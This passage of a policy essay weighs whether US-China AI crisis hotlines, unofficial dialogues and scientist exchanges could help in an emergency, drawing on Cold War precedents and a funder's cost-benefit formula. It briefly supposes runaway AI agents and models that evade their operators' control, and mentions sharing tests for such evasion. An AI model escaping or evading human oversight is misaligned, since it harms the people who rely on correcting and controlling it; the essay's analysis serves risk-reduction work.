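Sceptics doubt that the Chinese duty officer would confirm receipt within the hour, as she does in the first version. Freeman and McFarland report that Chinese leaders see hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders", which encourage Americans to take risks near China because they expect to talk their way out of trouble. Chinese strategists also write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain bargaining power. If so, silence is useful to Beijing because it leaves Washington guessing, and another hotline won't end that silence. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) called an AI hotline "of questionable value" because of how the earlier lines had performed.

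China's agreement to set up a channel in September doesn't answer this objection. Beijing has often negotiated over crisis communications to repair relations after a crisis, and then not used the results in the next one.

Freeman and McFarland also give a more ordinary explanation. In the Chinese system, orders travel down more easily than information travels up, and a junior official who talks to a foreign government on his own initiative risks being accused of foreign influence. Everyone therefore waits for the top leaders to decide on a response, which can take days. Ruhl has suggested a text-only line with a way to confirm that a message has arrived without formally replying. This would partly solve the problem, because a junior officer could use it without committing her government to anything.

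Both explanations are probably true, in different cases. The foreign ministry's 12-hour delay in 2001 seems to have happened because officials were waiting for instructions. The refusal in 2023 seems deliberate, since the defence ministry gave a political reason for it. In 2020, when Chinese commanders thought an American attack might be close, they were willing to listen.

The bombing in Belgrade is the closest match to the incident in Guangdong, and it is the sceptics' best case. The Americans had killed Chinese citizens by accident and Clinton wanted to explain, but Jiang refused his call for days. By then, though, Clinton could offer little more than an explanation and an apology. Chinese engineers could use a warning about runaway agents to stop damage that was still going on, so Beijing would have a reason to read the message even if it refused to talk. Nobody has tested this, but the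 possibility is a reason to design the line so that it still works when one side only reads.

A hotline is also more likely to work if Washington is the one sending the warning. American labs lead, so the first serious accident is more likely to involve an American model, and Beijing would then only have to receive the warning. The American lead therefore makes a hotline more useful, although sceptics cite it as an argument against links with China. If the runaway model were Chinese, Beijing would have to admit a failure to a rival within hours, and nothing in the record since 1998 suggests that it would.

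Americans have ignored warnings as well. In 1950 China repeatedly warned the United States, partly through intermediaries, not to advance into North Korea. American leaders thought China was bluffing, and the two countries went to war. According to the Quincy Institute, clearer communication over Vietnam led to a tacit understanding that China would stay out if the United States kept its ground war in the South. A Chinese message about a runaway model would help only if American officials took it seriously.

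### Contacts that stay open

If Beijing closes official channels when relations turn bad, other contacts might still carry a message. The best evidence for this comes from 2020. According to Freeman and McFarland, Chinese fears of an American attack reached the Pentagon partly through unofficial dialogues, so Milley knew what he had to deny. Both authors have an interest in such dialogues, because they worked at the US Institute of Peace, which took part in them until it was shut down. But they describe a specific event with a plausible chain of causes, which most claims for unofficial talks lack. Brookings and Tsinghua also continued their dialogue through the two years when the governments held no formal talks on AI.

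Quiet official contacts can also last. The United States and China began regular talks in the 1950s, when neither recognised the other and President Eisenhower was threatening China with nuclear weapons. The talks were reportedly little more than organised shouting, but they continued until 1971. Freeman and McFarland credit them with lowering the risk of war at several points. They suggest holding similar low-profile meetings today and having a non-political official in Washington who would stay in the job when presidents change.

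The evidence for technical contacts is weaker. In 2014 China suspended its participation in a joint working group on cybersecurity after the United States indicted Chinese hackers with alleged links to the military. That group is the nearest precedent for an official AI channel, and its technical subject didn't prevent the suspension. Engineers at private companies and universities may keep talking when officials stop, but nobody seems to have published a case of them passing on an urgent warning during a political crisis.

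Unofficial contacts also can't do the duty officer's work, such as ordering a power company to block a list of network addresses at three in the morning. A professor at Tsinghua could, however, tell an American friend that Beijing believes something false, and the friend could tell the Pentagon. There was time for that in 2020, because the Chinese commanders were worried about an attack that hadn't started.

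## Whether links must be trusted and built beforehand

The Tsinghua professor can correct a false belief in the Pentagon only if her American friend believes her and the two met before the crisis. Either condition can hold without the other, though advocates of channels often treat them as one, arguing that work must start now because a link needs trust and trust takes years to build. The American and Chinese militaries have had their telephone line since 2008, but neither side has come to trust it. In 1986, American scientists took instruments to a Soviet nuclear test site six weeks after signing an agreement, although the two governments trusted each other very little.

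### What there is to trust

Trust can mean believing that the other government has good intentions, that a particular person is honest, or that the officials on the other side understand the technology. Suppose a Chinese official says Beijing is testing whether its models can escape human control. An American who trusts Beijing's intentions will expect it to act on the results. If she trusts only the official's honesty, she will believe the tests are happening, but not that anyone will act on them. If she trusts only his understanding of the technology, she will believe he knows what such a test should look for.

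Understanding is easier to judge than honesty or intentions, because few people can bluff through an afternoon of technical questions. Judging honesty takes repeated dealings. Intentions are the hardest to judge because nobody can see them and a new leader can change them.

Many uses of a link don't require trusting the other side's intentions. Inspectors and sensors would check compliance with a verified limit, and engineers can test a warning about runaway AI agents by acting on it. A contact's honesty matters most when nobody can check the message in time. In 2020, the Americans who heard that China feared an attack had to judge whether their contacts were reporting a real fear or trying to influence the Pentagon.

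### AI safety in parallel

Sheehan argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that trust between the two powers is "both unrealistic and unnecessary". He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each government makes its own AI safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. Washington and Beijing would each make the most important decisions at home, and any binding agreement would be a bonus.

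Talks could still make models in both countries safer, for example if researchers explained how they test whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade its operator's control. They could also show each government what precautions the other is taking. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions will tend to assume it takes none, and may then drop their own.

Sheehan doesn't expect the Americans to believe everything they hear. He thinks a long discussion shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger, which, combined with an analysis of its interests, helps predict what it will do. That seems right, but the scientists whom Beijing sends may understand a danger much better than the officials who could stop a release. A government can also understand a danger and accept it to win a race. For a long pause, each government would need to know that the other had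 stopped, and confidence in the other's scientists wouldn't show that. Sheehan concedes that his approach may not be enough.

Brookings makes a similar claim about its dialogue with Tsinghua, which it says has relied on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. But Edelman, one of the American participants, was talking about the two governments, and seven years of meetings have probably created some trust between the participants themselves. His colleague Hass calls their progress "jagged" because several meetings can seem to achieve nothing before one achieves a lot. Shared interests alone don't explain this unevenness well, since both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war throughout. Political tensions might explain it. Whatever the cause, a funder could easily misjudge such a dialogue after two meetings.

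Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, write that taking part in multilateral efforts built "mutual trust" between the United States and China. As an example, they cite China's signing of the declaration at Britain's 2023 AI summit, which they call an early sign that it was willing to discuss AI safety. It was useful for Washington to know that China was willing to talk, but this was no reason to believe China's promises. A signed treaty doesn't prove trust either. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that governments often use arms control negotiations to pursue an advantage over their rivals.

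Trying to build trust can do harm. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, warn that participants may deliberately reveal sensitive information to win the other side's trust. Some safety techniques are sensitive too. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for instance, makes it easier to control but also more useful, including for military work. Sheehan would share a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, but researchers rarely know such percentages in advance. Guest and Williams suggest less risky topics, such as what companies have learned from assessing models before release. An organiser who only wants to find out how well the other side understands a danger can keep to such topics.

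### Pugwash and missile defence

The Pugwash conferences are the standard example of a link that took years to produce results. They began in 1957, when scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. American and Soviet scientists had almost no other chance at the time to discuss nuclear weapons with each other, according to Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*.

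By the early 1960s, some American scientists had concluded that defences against nuclear missiles were dangerous. If one country built them, the other would build more warheads to get through. In a crisis, each would also be tempted to strike first, because its defences would cope better with the few missiles its enemy had left after the attack. The Soviet view was that "defense is moral and offense is immoral", in the words of a memoir published by PIR Center (2024).

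In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument, but later that year, after more informal meetings with Americans, he became sympathetic to it. A 1989 Physics Today article, *Arms Control Physics*, credits two Soviet physicists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, with helping to persuade their government. Both attended a three-day meeting of a smaller Soviet-American study group in December 1967. The record in the National Security Archive also lists Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, who became President Nixon's national security adviser just over a year later. In 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defence sites.

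The treaty came 15 years after the first conference and eight years after the Americans began pressing their argument. The conferences let scientists talk repeatedly and come to believe in each other's sincerity. A Soviet physicist could ask an American many times why limits would be good for the Soviet Union, and decide that he meant what he said. Americans had worked out the idea at home, not at the conferences. Rani also finds no evidence that the governments used the conferences to share their plans, and thinks the meetings probably didn't increase trust between officials.

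William Foster, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made the same argument through an official channel when he had lunch with Ambassador Dobrynin on 16 January 1964. He added that a major system would cost at least $15–20 billion. PIR Center reports that the Soviet position was negative at the time, but that American reasoning reached Soviet leaders in the long run. It could have reached them through Dobrynin, the physicists or both.

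Historians disagree about how much the physicists mattered. Evangelista, who did much of his research in Moscow's archives, argues in *Unarmed Forces* that scientists' networks made an important difference to Soviet policy, though he acknowledges that many observers consider their influence negligible. Rani, who relies heavily on his work, thinks it about equally likely that Soviet leaders would have agreed anyway, because their advisers doubted that missile defence would work and Brezhnev wanted an arms control success. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, think Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly, but many of the relevant documents are still secret. According to *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, people closely involved in the treaty negotiations credited Pugwash. Their testimony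 is better evidence than the scientists' own accounts, though it doesn't show that the treaty would have failed without Pugwash.

Not everyone agrees that the influence was good. Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), argues that the American scientists represented weapons contractors and other military institutions, and used the theory of stability to justify more weapons research and dismiss disarmament as unrealistic. If he is right, a link can spread an idea partly because the idea suits the participants' employers. A dialogue made up mostly of AI company scientists could have the same problem.

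Pugwash didn't depend on trust between governments. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues recount in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (2019) that American critics called Pugwash a Communist front, while Soviet hawks accused it of serving Western imperialism. In the early 1960s, the State Department barred some of the government's arms control advisers from holding separate talks with Soviet scientists under Pugwash's auspices.

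### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

The study group that Kissinger had attended last met in August 1975. Its Ford Foundation grant then ran out, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*, a guide to its archives. When relations worsened in the early 1980s, scientists had to work through new committees, but these included some of the same people. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*, the physicist Richard Garwin recalls visiting Moscow with the study group. He also joined a new committee at the US National Academy of Sciences.

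*How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, by the physicists von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), describes what followed President Reagan's 1983 announcement of plans for a missile defence in space. The Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov set up a committee to talk to American scientists, and an exchange of letters led to visits. Velikhov accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev on a trip to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser to him after Gorbachev took power in 1985.

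In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests, but Reagan wasn't interested in joining him. American opponents of a test ban claimed that the Soviet Union could hide explosions by setting them off in huge caverns, and that this would weaken the shock waves by a factor of 300. The Soviet government feared American demands for many inspections.

In May 1986, at a workshop in Moscow, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that American and Soviet scientists monitor each other's nuclear test sites. Velikhov got his government's approval over a weekend. The two sides signed an agreement on 28 May, and the Americans reached Kazakhstan on 9 July, according to the council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). Within days they installed the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site, the Los Angeles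 Times reported in *The World* (1986).

The link was about three years old by then, and it made possible a demonstration that neither government was going to arrange. The Reagan administration didn't want a test ban, so it had little reason to negotiate the access needed to show that a ban could work. The scientists wanted to prove that verification was no obstacle, and they chose instruments that picked up higher frequencies, which made it easier to tell explosions from earthquakes.

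An American could believe the seismometer readings without trusting Soviet intentions. But the project moved quickly because Gorbachev trusted his adviser Velikhov. Pugwash, if it worked, also depended on Soviet leaders listening to their own physicists. A leader's trust in his own adviser gets much less attention than trust between countries. Foreigners can't create that trust, but they can look for people who already have it, such as Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan in China.

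The effect on policy is less certain. Von Hippel and colleagues say that the Soviet display of openness had a dramatic impact in the House of Representatives, which voted in August 1986 to halt all but the smallest tests if the Soviet Union did the same. All three took part in these events, so they may overstate its effect. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, and supporters of a halt in the US Senate did not win one until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The Soviet collapse explains the American halt at least as well as the seismometers do.

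### Exchanges between weapons laboratories

American and Chinese weapons scientists built a similar link in the 1990s. Danny Stillman, who led technical intelligence work at the Los Alamos laboratory, began visiting Chinese nuclear weapons sites in 1990. In the mid-1990s, Los Alamos and two other American laboratories started a formal programme with the academy that designs China's warheads. They worked on arms control technology, including ways to guard and account for nuclear material, and avoided weapon design. In July 1998 they jointly demonstrated some of this technology in Beijing.

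That was eight years after Stillman's first visit and three or four years after the formal programme began. The exchanges gave Chinese weapons scientists practical experience with the tools of arms control, which diplomats couldn't have given them. They also gave the United States a rare view of China's nuclear complex.

In May 1999 a US House committee led by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing information about America's most advanced warheads. The exchanges ended amid the uproar. The government had already dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos whom it suspected of spying for China. Prosecutors never charged him with passing secrets to China. He spent nine months in solitary confinement, then pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified information, and the judge apologised to him.

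Experts still dispute how much China stole and how much the stolen information helped it. Later in 1999 a group of scholars at Stanford University, including a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, criticised the Cox report for errors and unsupported conclusions. The exchanges ended even though they may have leaked little. The two governments resumed work on nuclear security in the 2000s and opened a joint training centre in Beijing in 2016.

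In this case, distrust between governments did destroy a link, which is easy to forget when reading Sheehan's argument. Two governments don't need to trust each other to start talking, but each must believe the talks aren't helping the other spy. An AI exchange would be less vulnerable to accusations of spying if its organisers published its agenda and kept to it. Even then, a scandal elsewhere could end it, and Chinese-born researchers in America would probably suffer most.

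### How fast governments can move

Governments have sometimes built links much faster than these scientists did. The Cuban missile crisis ended in October 1962, Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline the following June, and the line was working by the end of August. The official AI talks took six months to arrange under Biden and about four under Trump.

| Link | First contact between the people involved | What it produced | Time since first contact | Time since both sides gave the go-ahead |
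|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash | 1957 | Perhaps the treaty of 1972 | 15 years | 2½ years, from the start of official arms talks |
| Seismic monitoring | About 1983 | A station in Kazakhstan, 1986 | 3 years | 6 weeks |
| Laboratory exchanges | 1990 | A joint demonstration, 1998 | 8 years | 3–4 years |
| Moscow hotline | Diplomats were already in touch | A working line, 1963 | Not applicable | 10 weeks |
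| Official AI talks | 2024, in Geneva | A first round under Trump, 2026 | 2 years | 4 months |

Once both sides wanted something, they usually got it within months. The years before that were only partly preparation, because the scientists spent much of them waiting for leaders to take an interest. The founders of Pugwash hadn't met to prepare a treaty on missile defence.

But the quick agreements were simple, or somebody had done the difficult work earlier. The hotline needed teleprinters, cables and translators. In disarmament proposals of spring 1962, months before the Cuban missile crisis, both governments had also called for better communication between heads of government. In July 1963 negotiators took less than two weeks to agree on a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but experts from both sides had met in Geneva five years earlier to study how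 to detect tests. The negotiators left out underground tests because the two sides still hadn't agreed how to verify them. The American demand for inspections was still a problem when Velikhov and Cochran met in 1986.

The AI talks have followed the same pattern. The presidents could announce an incident channel quickly because they didn't first have to settle the definitions that a working channel needs. An early link is therefore most useful for technical work that leaders can't speed up. The people doing that work need to know the subject and each other, but they don't need to have been friends for ten years.

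### Links and AI timelines

A link started today that needs five to ten years to mature would be ready between 2031 and 2036. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. Its forecasters give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

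These forecasts have changed quickly. Before the update, even the forecaster with the earliest date gave only a 50% chance of such an AI researcher before 2029. A funder can't safely rely on any single date, but can use the range of possible dates to compare old links with new ones.

Suppose a funder thinks there is an 80% chance that the dangerous period starts within seven years. A new link that takes seven years to mature would then have only a 20% chance of being ready in time, while an existing link is ready already. If the two would be equally useful once ready, saving the existing link is worth five times as much as starting a new one. For a funder who puts the chance of danger within seven years at 40%, it is worth about 1.7 times as much. These probabilities are invented, and the calculation undervalues new links because it treats one that matures late as worthless, even though the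 danger will continue after it begins.

The advantage of old links applies only to those that would otherwise close. The 1970s study group may have been such a link, since its meetings stopped when its grant ran out. A dialogue with secure funding and willing hosts gains little from another donor's promise to keep it going.

Short timelines don't rule out new work, because a new project can use an old relationship. Cochran's stations took only six weeks to arrange, partly because Velikhov already knew American physicists and had influence with Gorbachev. Engineers who wanted to test a sensor for AI chips with Chinese colleagues could ask Tsinghua or Concordia AI for introductions instead of spending years finding the right people. Some new links can also form quickly. Two teams of incident responders can learn in a few meetings whether the other understands the problem, and they can agree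 on a reporting form without becoming friends.

Fellowships for young scholars take much longer to produce useful contacts. A student who goes to Beijing in 2027 may know somebody on the State Council's staff by 2037. That will not help in a crisis in 2028, but it could be extremely valuable if AI progresses more slowly than the forecasters expect, or if a pause gives governments another decade.

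## What one more person, meeting or dollar adds

A young scholar who spends ten years getting to know Chinese officials could have spent that time on other work. The usual argument for spending it this way is that hardly anyone else does. 80,000 Hours guesses that only about 100 people worldwide work full time on improving coordination between China and the West on AI.

The charity reached that figure by guessing that fewer than 1,000 people worked full time on AI governance, and that fewer than a tenth of them worked on coordination with China. It based the second guess on two Western organisations, where three of the 60 staff worked on topics related to China in October 2021. Applying that 5% share to 1,000 people gives a total of 50, or 33 if only two of the staff had worked on China. The count also missed Chinese organisations such as Concordia AI.

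80,000 Hours has since added events from 2025 to its page, but it still dates the figure to 2021 and calls its research a shallow investigation. The number is probably higher now, because the official talks and the International Dialogues on AI Safety both began after 2021. The field is still small, but nobody seems to know its current size.

The charity 80,000 Hours expects the typical person who takes this career path to have little effect, because four things have to go right. The person must be in a position to influence important decisions when governments or companies make them, and must have the judgement to push in the right direction. AI must turn out to matter as much as people fear. Coordination must be possible, but not so easy that it would have happened anyway. If each condition had an independent one-in-three chance of being met, all four would be met in about one career in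 80. 80,000 Hours still recommends the work to people who are especially suited to it, because a rare success could have an enormous effect and knowledge of China is useful in other jobs.

That is a reasonable way to choose a career, but having few colleagues doesn't raise all four chances. A field can be small because funders have overlooked it, or because people tried the work and found that it seldom succeeds. Asking people who have tried it helps to tell which.

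### Which topics look promising

Kimmel did that on a small scale. Respondents to the poll rated each topic from 1 to 5 for value and feasibility. The seven former US officials were more pessimistic about what official talks could achieve than the six participants in unofficial dialogues. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the dialogue participants thought it more urgent.

Four topics ranked highest when Kimmel combined feasibility and value: AI's help with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. The first three are nearly a single topic, how to stop a terrorist from using AI to make something like a pathogen.

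Each group has a bias. The former officials know how Chinese negotiators behave, but much of their experience comes from before AI models could break into well-defended networks. The dialogue participants know the technology and their current Chinese counterparts, but people who thought such talks were hopeless would probably not have joined them. A single rating can also noticeably change a group's average. If one of the seven officials had rated a topic 2 instead of 4, the average would have dropped by more than a quarter of a point. All thirteen rated official talks, so a funder can't use their answers to estimate what another unofficial dialogue would add.

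In *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues looked for common ground in documents instead. In April 2024 they collected 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or type of rule each discussed, then judged how closely the two countries agreed. They recommend four sets of talks.

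| Who should talk | What about | Bearing on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| The two governments | Testing models for dangerous abilities and keeping those abilities from non-state actors | Direct |
| Standards bodies | Testing the reliability and robustness of commercial products | Indirect |
| Industry groups | Labelling AI-generated content so that people can trace it | Slight |
| Unofficial dialogues | New ideas such as compute thresholds, registering models and using AI to make AI safer | Direct if a government takes them up |

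*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) recommends government talks on topics that closely match those that led Kimmel's poll. Kimmel took some of the poll's twelve topics from an earlier version of that study, so the match is weaker confirmation than it looks. Hass and Edelman, who approach the subject from the Brookings dialogue on military AI, also describe AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats as shared concerns.

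Siddiqui and colleagues found the strongest agreement on risks that have little to do with catastrophe, such as unreliable systems and users who can't tell how a system works. They found only moderate agreement on dangerous abilities. In 2024, for example, a draft Chinese safety standard mentioned the use of AI to create chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference.

The study notes that common ground doesn't show where talks would be most valuable. It may even show where talks would add least, since two governments that already agree have less to learn from each other. A funder should look for topics on which the two sides could agree but haven't yet. The evidence is also dated, because many of the American passages come from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has rescinded, and Chinese policy documents have since begun to cover loss of control.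 Attention to extreme risks has probably grown in Chinese policy and shrunk in American policy.

### What engagement can cost

Talking to China about AI can do harm in several ways, and how much depends on who is talking.

Researchers at a dialogue could give away methods that make models more capable. Guest and colleagues think a dialogue adds little to this danger, because anyone who wants to share such a method can already publish it, and anyone who thinks it should stay secret will presumably keep quiet at a dialogue too. This is convincing about deliberate sharing but less so about accidental disclosure, because a researcher who explains how to test for a dangerous ability may also explain how to bring it out. Singer would let the two sides discuss how to organise a red team, a group that attacks a model to find its faults. But he would forbid them to share the prompts they use to extract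 sensitive data, or specialist knowledge in fields like biology.

Guest and Williams, by contrast, are willing to share technical details of tests for abilities that could help a model evade its overseers. The two positions are compatible, because a test for evasion would help a terrorist very little, while a good test for bioweapons is partly a set of instructions for making them. But organisers still face an awkward choice, because the misuse topics that Kimmel's panel rated highest are also the ones where a leak would do the most damage.

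Each side can also use the talks to gather intelligence. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that some former American officials count this as a benefit, because the United States would learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials will hope to learn the same about America. The effect on catastrophic risk depends on what they find out. A government has less reason to rush if it learns that its rival is testing for loss of control, but learning about the rival's vulnerabilities would show it where to attack.

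A government may use talks to avoid acting. Kimmel, who favours talks, concedes that drawn-out negotiations preserve the status quo, which in some areas is almost certainly what China wants. Either government might also want an item for a summit communiqué, or a reputation as a responsible power, without changing anything. Kimmel replies that some topics still serve both countries' interests. No binding rule between the two countries was close to completion, so there was little for Beijing to stall. Stalling would do much more harm if Congress put off regulating American labs until it heard what China would do. Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" avoids this because each government acts at home without waiting for the other.

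A signed agreement could give better cover than talks. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, advises Washington to talk but sign nothing, citing two earlier treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships until Japan withdrew in 1934 and built as it liked, while the other signatories had designed their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. The institute thinks an AI agreement would fail in the same ways, because AI has no equivalent of a ship's tonnage.

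The naval treaty is a poor example of a verification problem, because Japan left openly and better inspection would not have kept it in. Compute is also a rough equivalent of tonnage, though it is easier to hide. The biological weapons convention is a better warning, since it had no inspections and a bare promise about AI would have none either. But R Street Institute does not object to crisis lines and praises the one between Washington and Moscow, so its criticism hardly applies to an incident channel.

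The most damaging mistake would be for Washington to ease its export controls on chips in return for Chinese promises about AI safety. Singer wants the United States to reject such a trade in 2026, as it did in 2024. China would keep the chips if it broke its promises, and large exports could remove most of the American lead in compute. Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic talks, where officials already discuss them. But the AI dialogue is now part of those talks, so keeping the two subjects apart depends on the discipline of negotiators who deal with both in the same week.

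Refusing outright to discuss chips could also rule out a verified cap on training, if Beijing would accept one only in exchange for chips. Washington could consider supplying chips to data centres under foreign inspection while still refusing to trade unrestricted chips for a promise. This problem arises almost entirely in official talks, because engineers at an unofficial meeting have no chips to offer.

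Taking part in these channels could damage a person's career. Guest and colleagues warn that outsiders may see participants as dealing with an adversary, as happened to some who attended the Pugwash conferences. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, has suggested that a long stay in China or close contact with Chinese nationals could make it harder to get an American security clearance. 80,000 Hours has heard that even a visit might exclude someone from some Western government jobs. An engineer who attends three workshops in Beijing could therefore lose the chance to work on the American end of the incident line.

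This doesn't happen to everyone. Matthew Pottinger worked as a journalist in Beijing until 2005 and became deputy national security adviser in 2019. But 80,000 Hours thinks that people who worked for foreign media have an easier time than those who worked for organisations tied to the Chinese government. Guest and colleagues recommend inviting people from other countries, and hawks as well as doves, so that a dialogue looks less like a private arrangement with Beijing. Organisers could also choose people who depend less on a security clearance, such as retired officials and scientists who aren't American.

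### Whether official talks replace unofficial ones

Now that the governments meet, funders face an open question about whether private dialogues are still needed. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, has written that nothing substitutes for direct contact between governments. He is surely right that a professor can't commit a ministry, but a ministry might still need outside experts even when it has its own talks.

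How much one more person adds depends on the work they do. Official talks mostly replace someone who carries messages between Washington and Beijing, since Treasury Secretary Bessent can ask Vice-Premier He Lifeng directly. But the talks make it more valuable to have someone working out which events should count as AI incidents, because there is now an official who needs the answer.

She may also be a backup when governments stop speaking. Suppose Beijing suspends official talks for a quarter of the next ten years. If emergencies were equally likely at any time, a backup would have a quarter of the value it would have if the governments never talked at all. But a suspension usually means that something has gone badly wrong, so emergencies may be more likely during one. If half of all emergencies fell in those periods, the backup would have half that value.

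Unofficial talks have stayed active since the official ones resumed. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch 2026) describes an informal network of think tanks and universities that was busy with such meetings in the week before Xi's visit to the United States. This could mean that the two kinds of talks help each other, or just that organisers and donors follow the news. A better test is whether officials ask for help. Kimmel suggests that Washington invite public comments on the AI dialogue, as it did for a planned board of trade with China, and that negotiators spend more time on the margins of the unofficial dialogues. The unofficial work adds something to the official talks if officials use what they hear, but a funder should be more doubtful if they never ask.

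### A thirteenth dialogue or an engineer for the incident line

Concordia AI counts twelve dialogues, and a thirteenth might add little. Suppose that each dialogue has a 20% chance of including somebody who could get an urgent message to the right person in Beijing, and that these chances are independent. The first dialogue adds 20 percentage points to the chance that at least one includes such a person. Twelve bring the total to 93%, and the thirteenth adds only 1.4 points. It would add even less if the same professors attended all of them, as some probably do.

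But if only three of the twelve deal with catastrophic risk, the next one that does would add about 10 points. A funder needs to know who attends the existing dialogues and what they discuss before deciding that there are already enough. A general meeting on "AI and US-China relations" would probably add little, but one for biosecurity specialists, or for engineers who handle security incidents at the labs, might add more.

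Technical work on the incident channel has different returns, because the channel is useless until every part is in place. Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue with four jobs. Two of them, agreeing on shared definitions and setting notification procedures, have to come first. An engineer who had worked in security at an AI lab could contribute without influence in the Politburo. She could draft a one-page alert form in both languages with Chinese counterparts, ask each American lab to name someone who can shut down a model at any hour, and run an exercise with officials to find out where a warning gets stuck.

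A charity can pay for most of that work, but only the two governments can appoint duty officers and tell them to answer. The governments may also have capable people quietly doing all of it already, in which case the engineer would add almost nothing. Governments seldom announce who is drafting their forms, so their public silence about the channel doesn't show whether anyone is doing the work. She should first ask the officials concerned, which takes little effort.

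### The formula with numbers in it

Nobody has measured the inputs to the formula for marginal value, V = p × (q₁ − q₀) × H − D, so all the values used here are invented to show how the result changes with them.

Suppose there is a 20% chance (p) that somebody needs a link to Beijing in the next five years, and a 0.1% to 1% chance (q₁ − q₀) that the extra effort decides the outcome if they do. Suppose also that the effort has a 0.05% chance of causing as much harm as it is meant to avert, which is the same expected harm as a 5% chance of causing one-hundredth as much.

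At the low end, the benefit is 20% × 0.1%, or 0.02% of H. Subtracting the expected harm of 0.05% leaves V at −0.03%, so the effort does more harm than good. At the high end, the benefit is 20% × 1%, or 0.2% of H, and V is +0.15%. The effort breaks even when q₁ − q₀ is 0.25%, a one-in-400 chance of deciding the outcome. The table also shows V for smaller and larger expected harms.

| Chance that the effort decides the outcome | V if D is 0.01% of H | V if D is 0.05% of H | V if D is 0.1% of H |
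|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +0.01% | −0.03% | −0.08% |
| 0.25% | +0.04% | 0 | −0.05% |
| 0.5% | +0.09% | +0.05% | 0 |
| 1% | +0.19% | +0.15% | +0.10% |

The chance of deciding the outcome, q₁ − q₀, matters most here because it is the least certain input. Doubling p would have the same effect as doubling q₁ − q₀, but estimates of p rarely differ by a factor of ten. With q₁ − q₀ fixed at 0.5%, p would have to range from 4% to 40% to change the result tenfold. The argument over whether American labs lead is mostly about p, so even if it were settled, a funder might still not know whether a particular grant is worth making.

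The engineer's work is an example of where in the range a real project might fall. Suppose she gets the incident line working three months sooner. If the 20% chance of need is spread evenly over the five years, there is a 1% chance that the need falls in those three months. Suppose also that the line would work in 15% of incidents and decide the outcome whenever it worked. The benefit is then 0.15% of H, the same as from a 0.75% chance of deciding the outcome, which is near the top of the range. But if there is only a one-in-ten chance that she speeds anything up, the benefit drops to 0.015% of H. That is less than the 0.05% allowed for harm, though D should be well below that for somebody who drafts forms and handles no secrets.

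We can check both ends of the range against the estimate of 100 people. If each of them had a separate 1% chance of deciding the outcome, together they would decide it every time, and nothing in the history of these talks suggests they have that much influence. Their chances could add up to more than 100% only if several people were each needed for the same success, like people building different parts of one telephone line. At 0.1% each, they would decide one case in ten, which is easier to believe.

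The estimate of harm also seems too high for people who mostly write papers and hold meetings. If each of 100 people had a 0.05% chance of causing a disaster as large as the one they hope to prevent, the field would have about a 5% chance of causing one. If both the benefit and the harm are smaller, the value of an average extra person is probably close to zero and could be positive or negative. A few people in the right jobs could be worth far more, which fits 80,000 Hours' view that most careers in this field will achieve little but a few could achieve a great deal.

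### The same dollar spent elsewhere

A positive V isn't enough to justify a grant, because the money could do more good elsewhere. Spending on American policy can reduce risk even if no crisis ever requires someone to reach Beijing. A rule that made American labs report dangerous incidents within an hour would apply to the models that become dangerous first. It would also produce information to send over the incident line, so a supporter of the line might choose to fund work on the rule first. However, the rule could fail in Congress, and the AI companies can outspend any charity that campaigns for it.

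Technical safety research has a similar advantage. If a researcher in California finds a reliable way to keep a model under human control and publishes it, a lab in Shanghai can use it without the two ever meeting. Research can also fail, and some of it makes models more capable as well as safer. But it can help whether or not the two governments are friendly.

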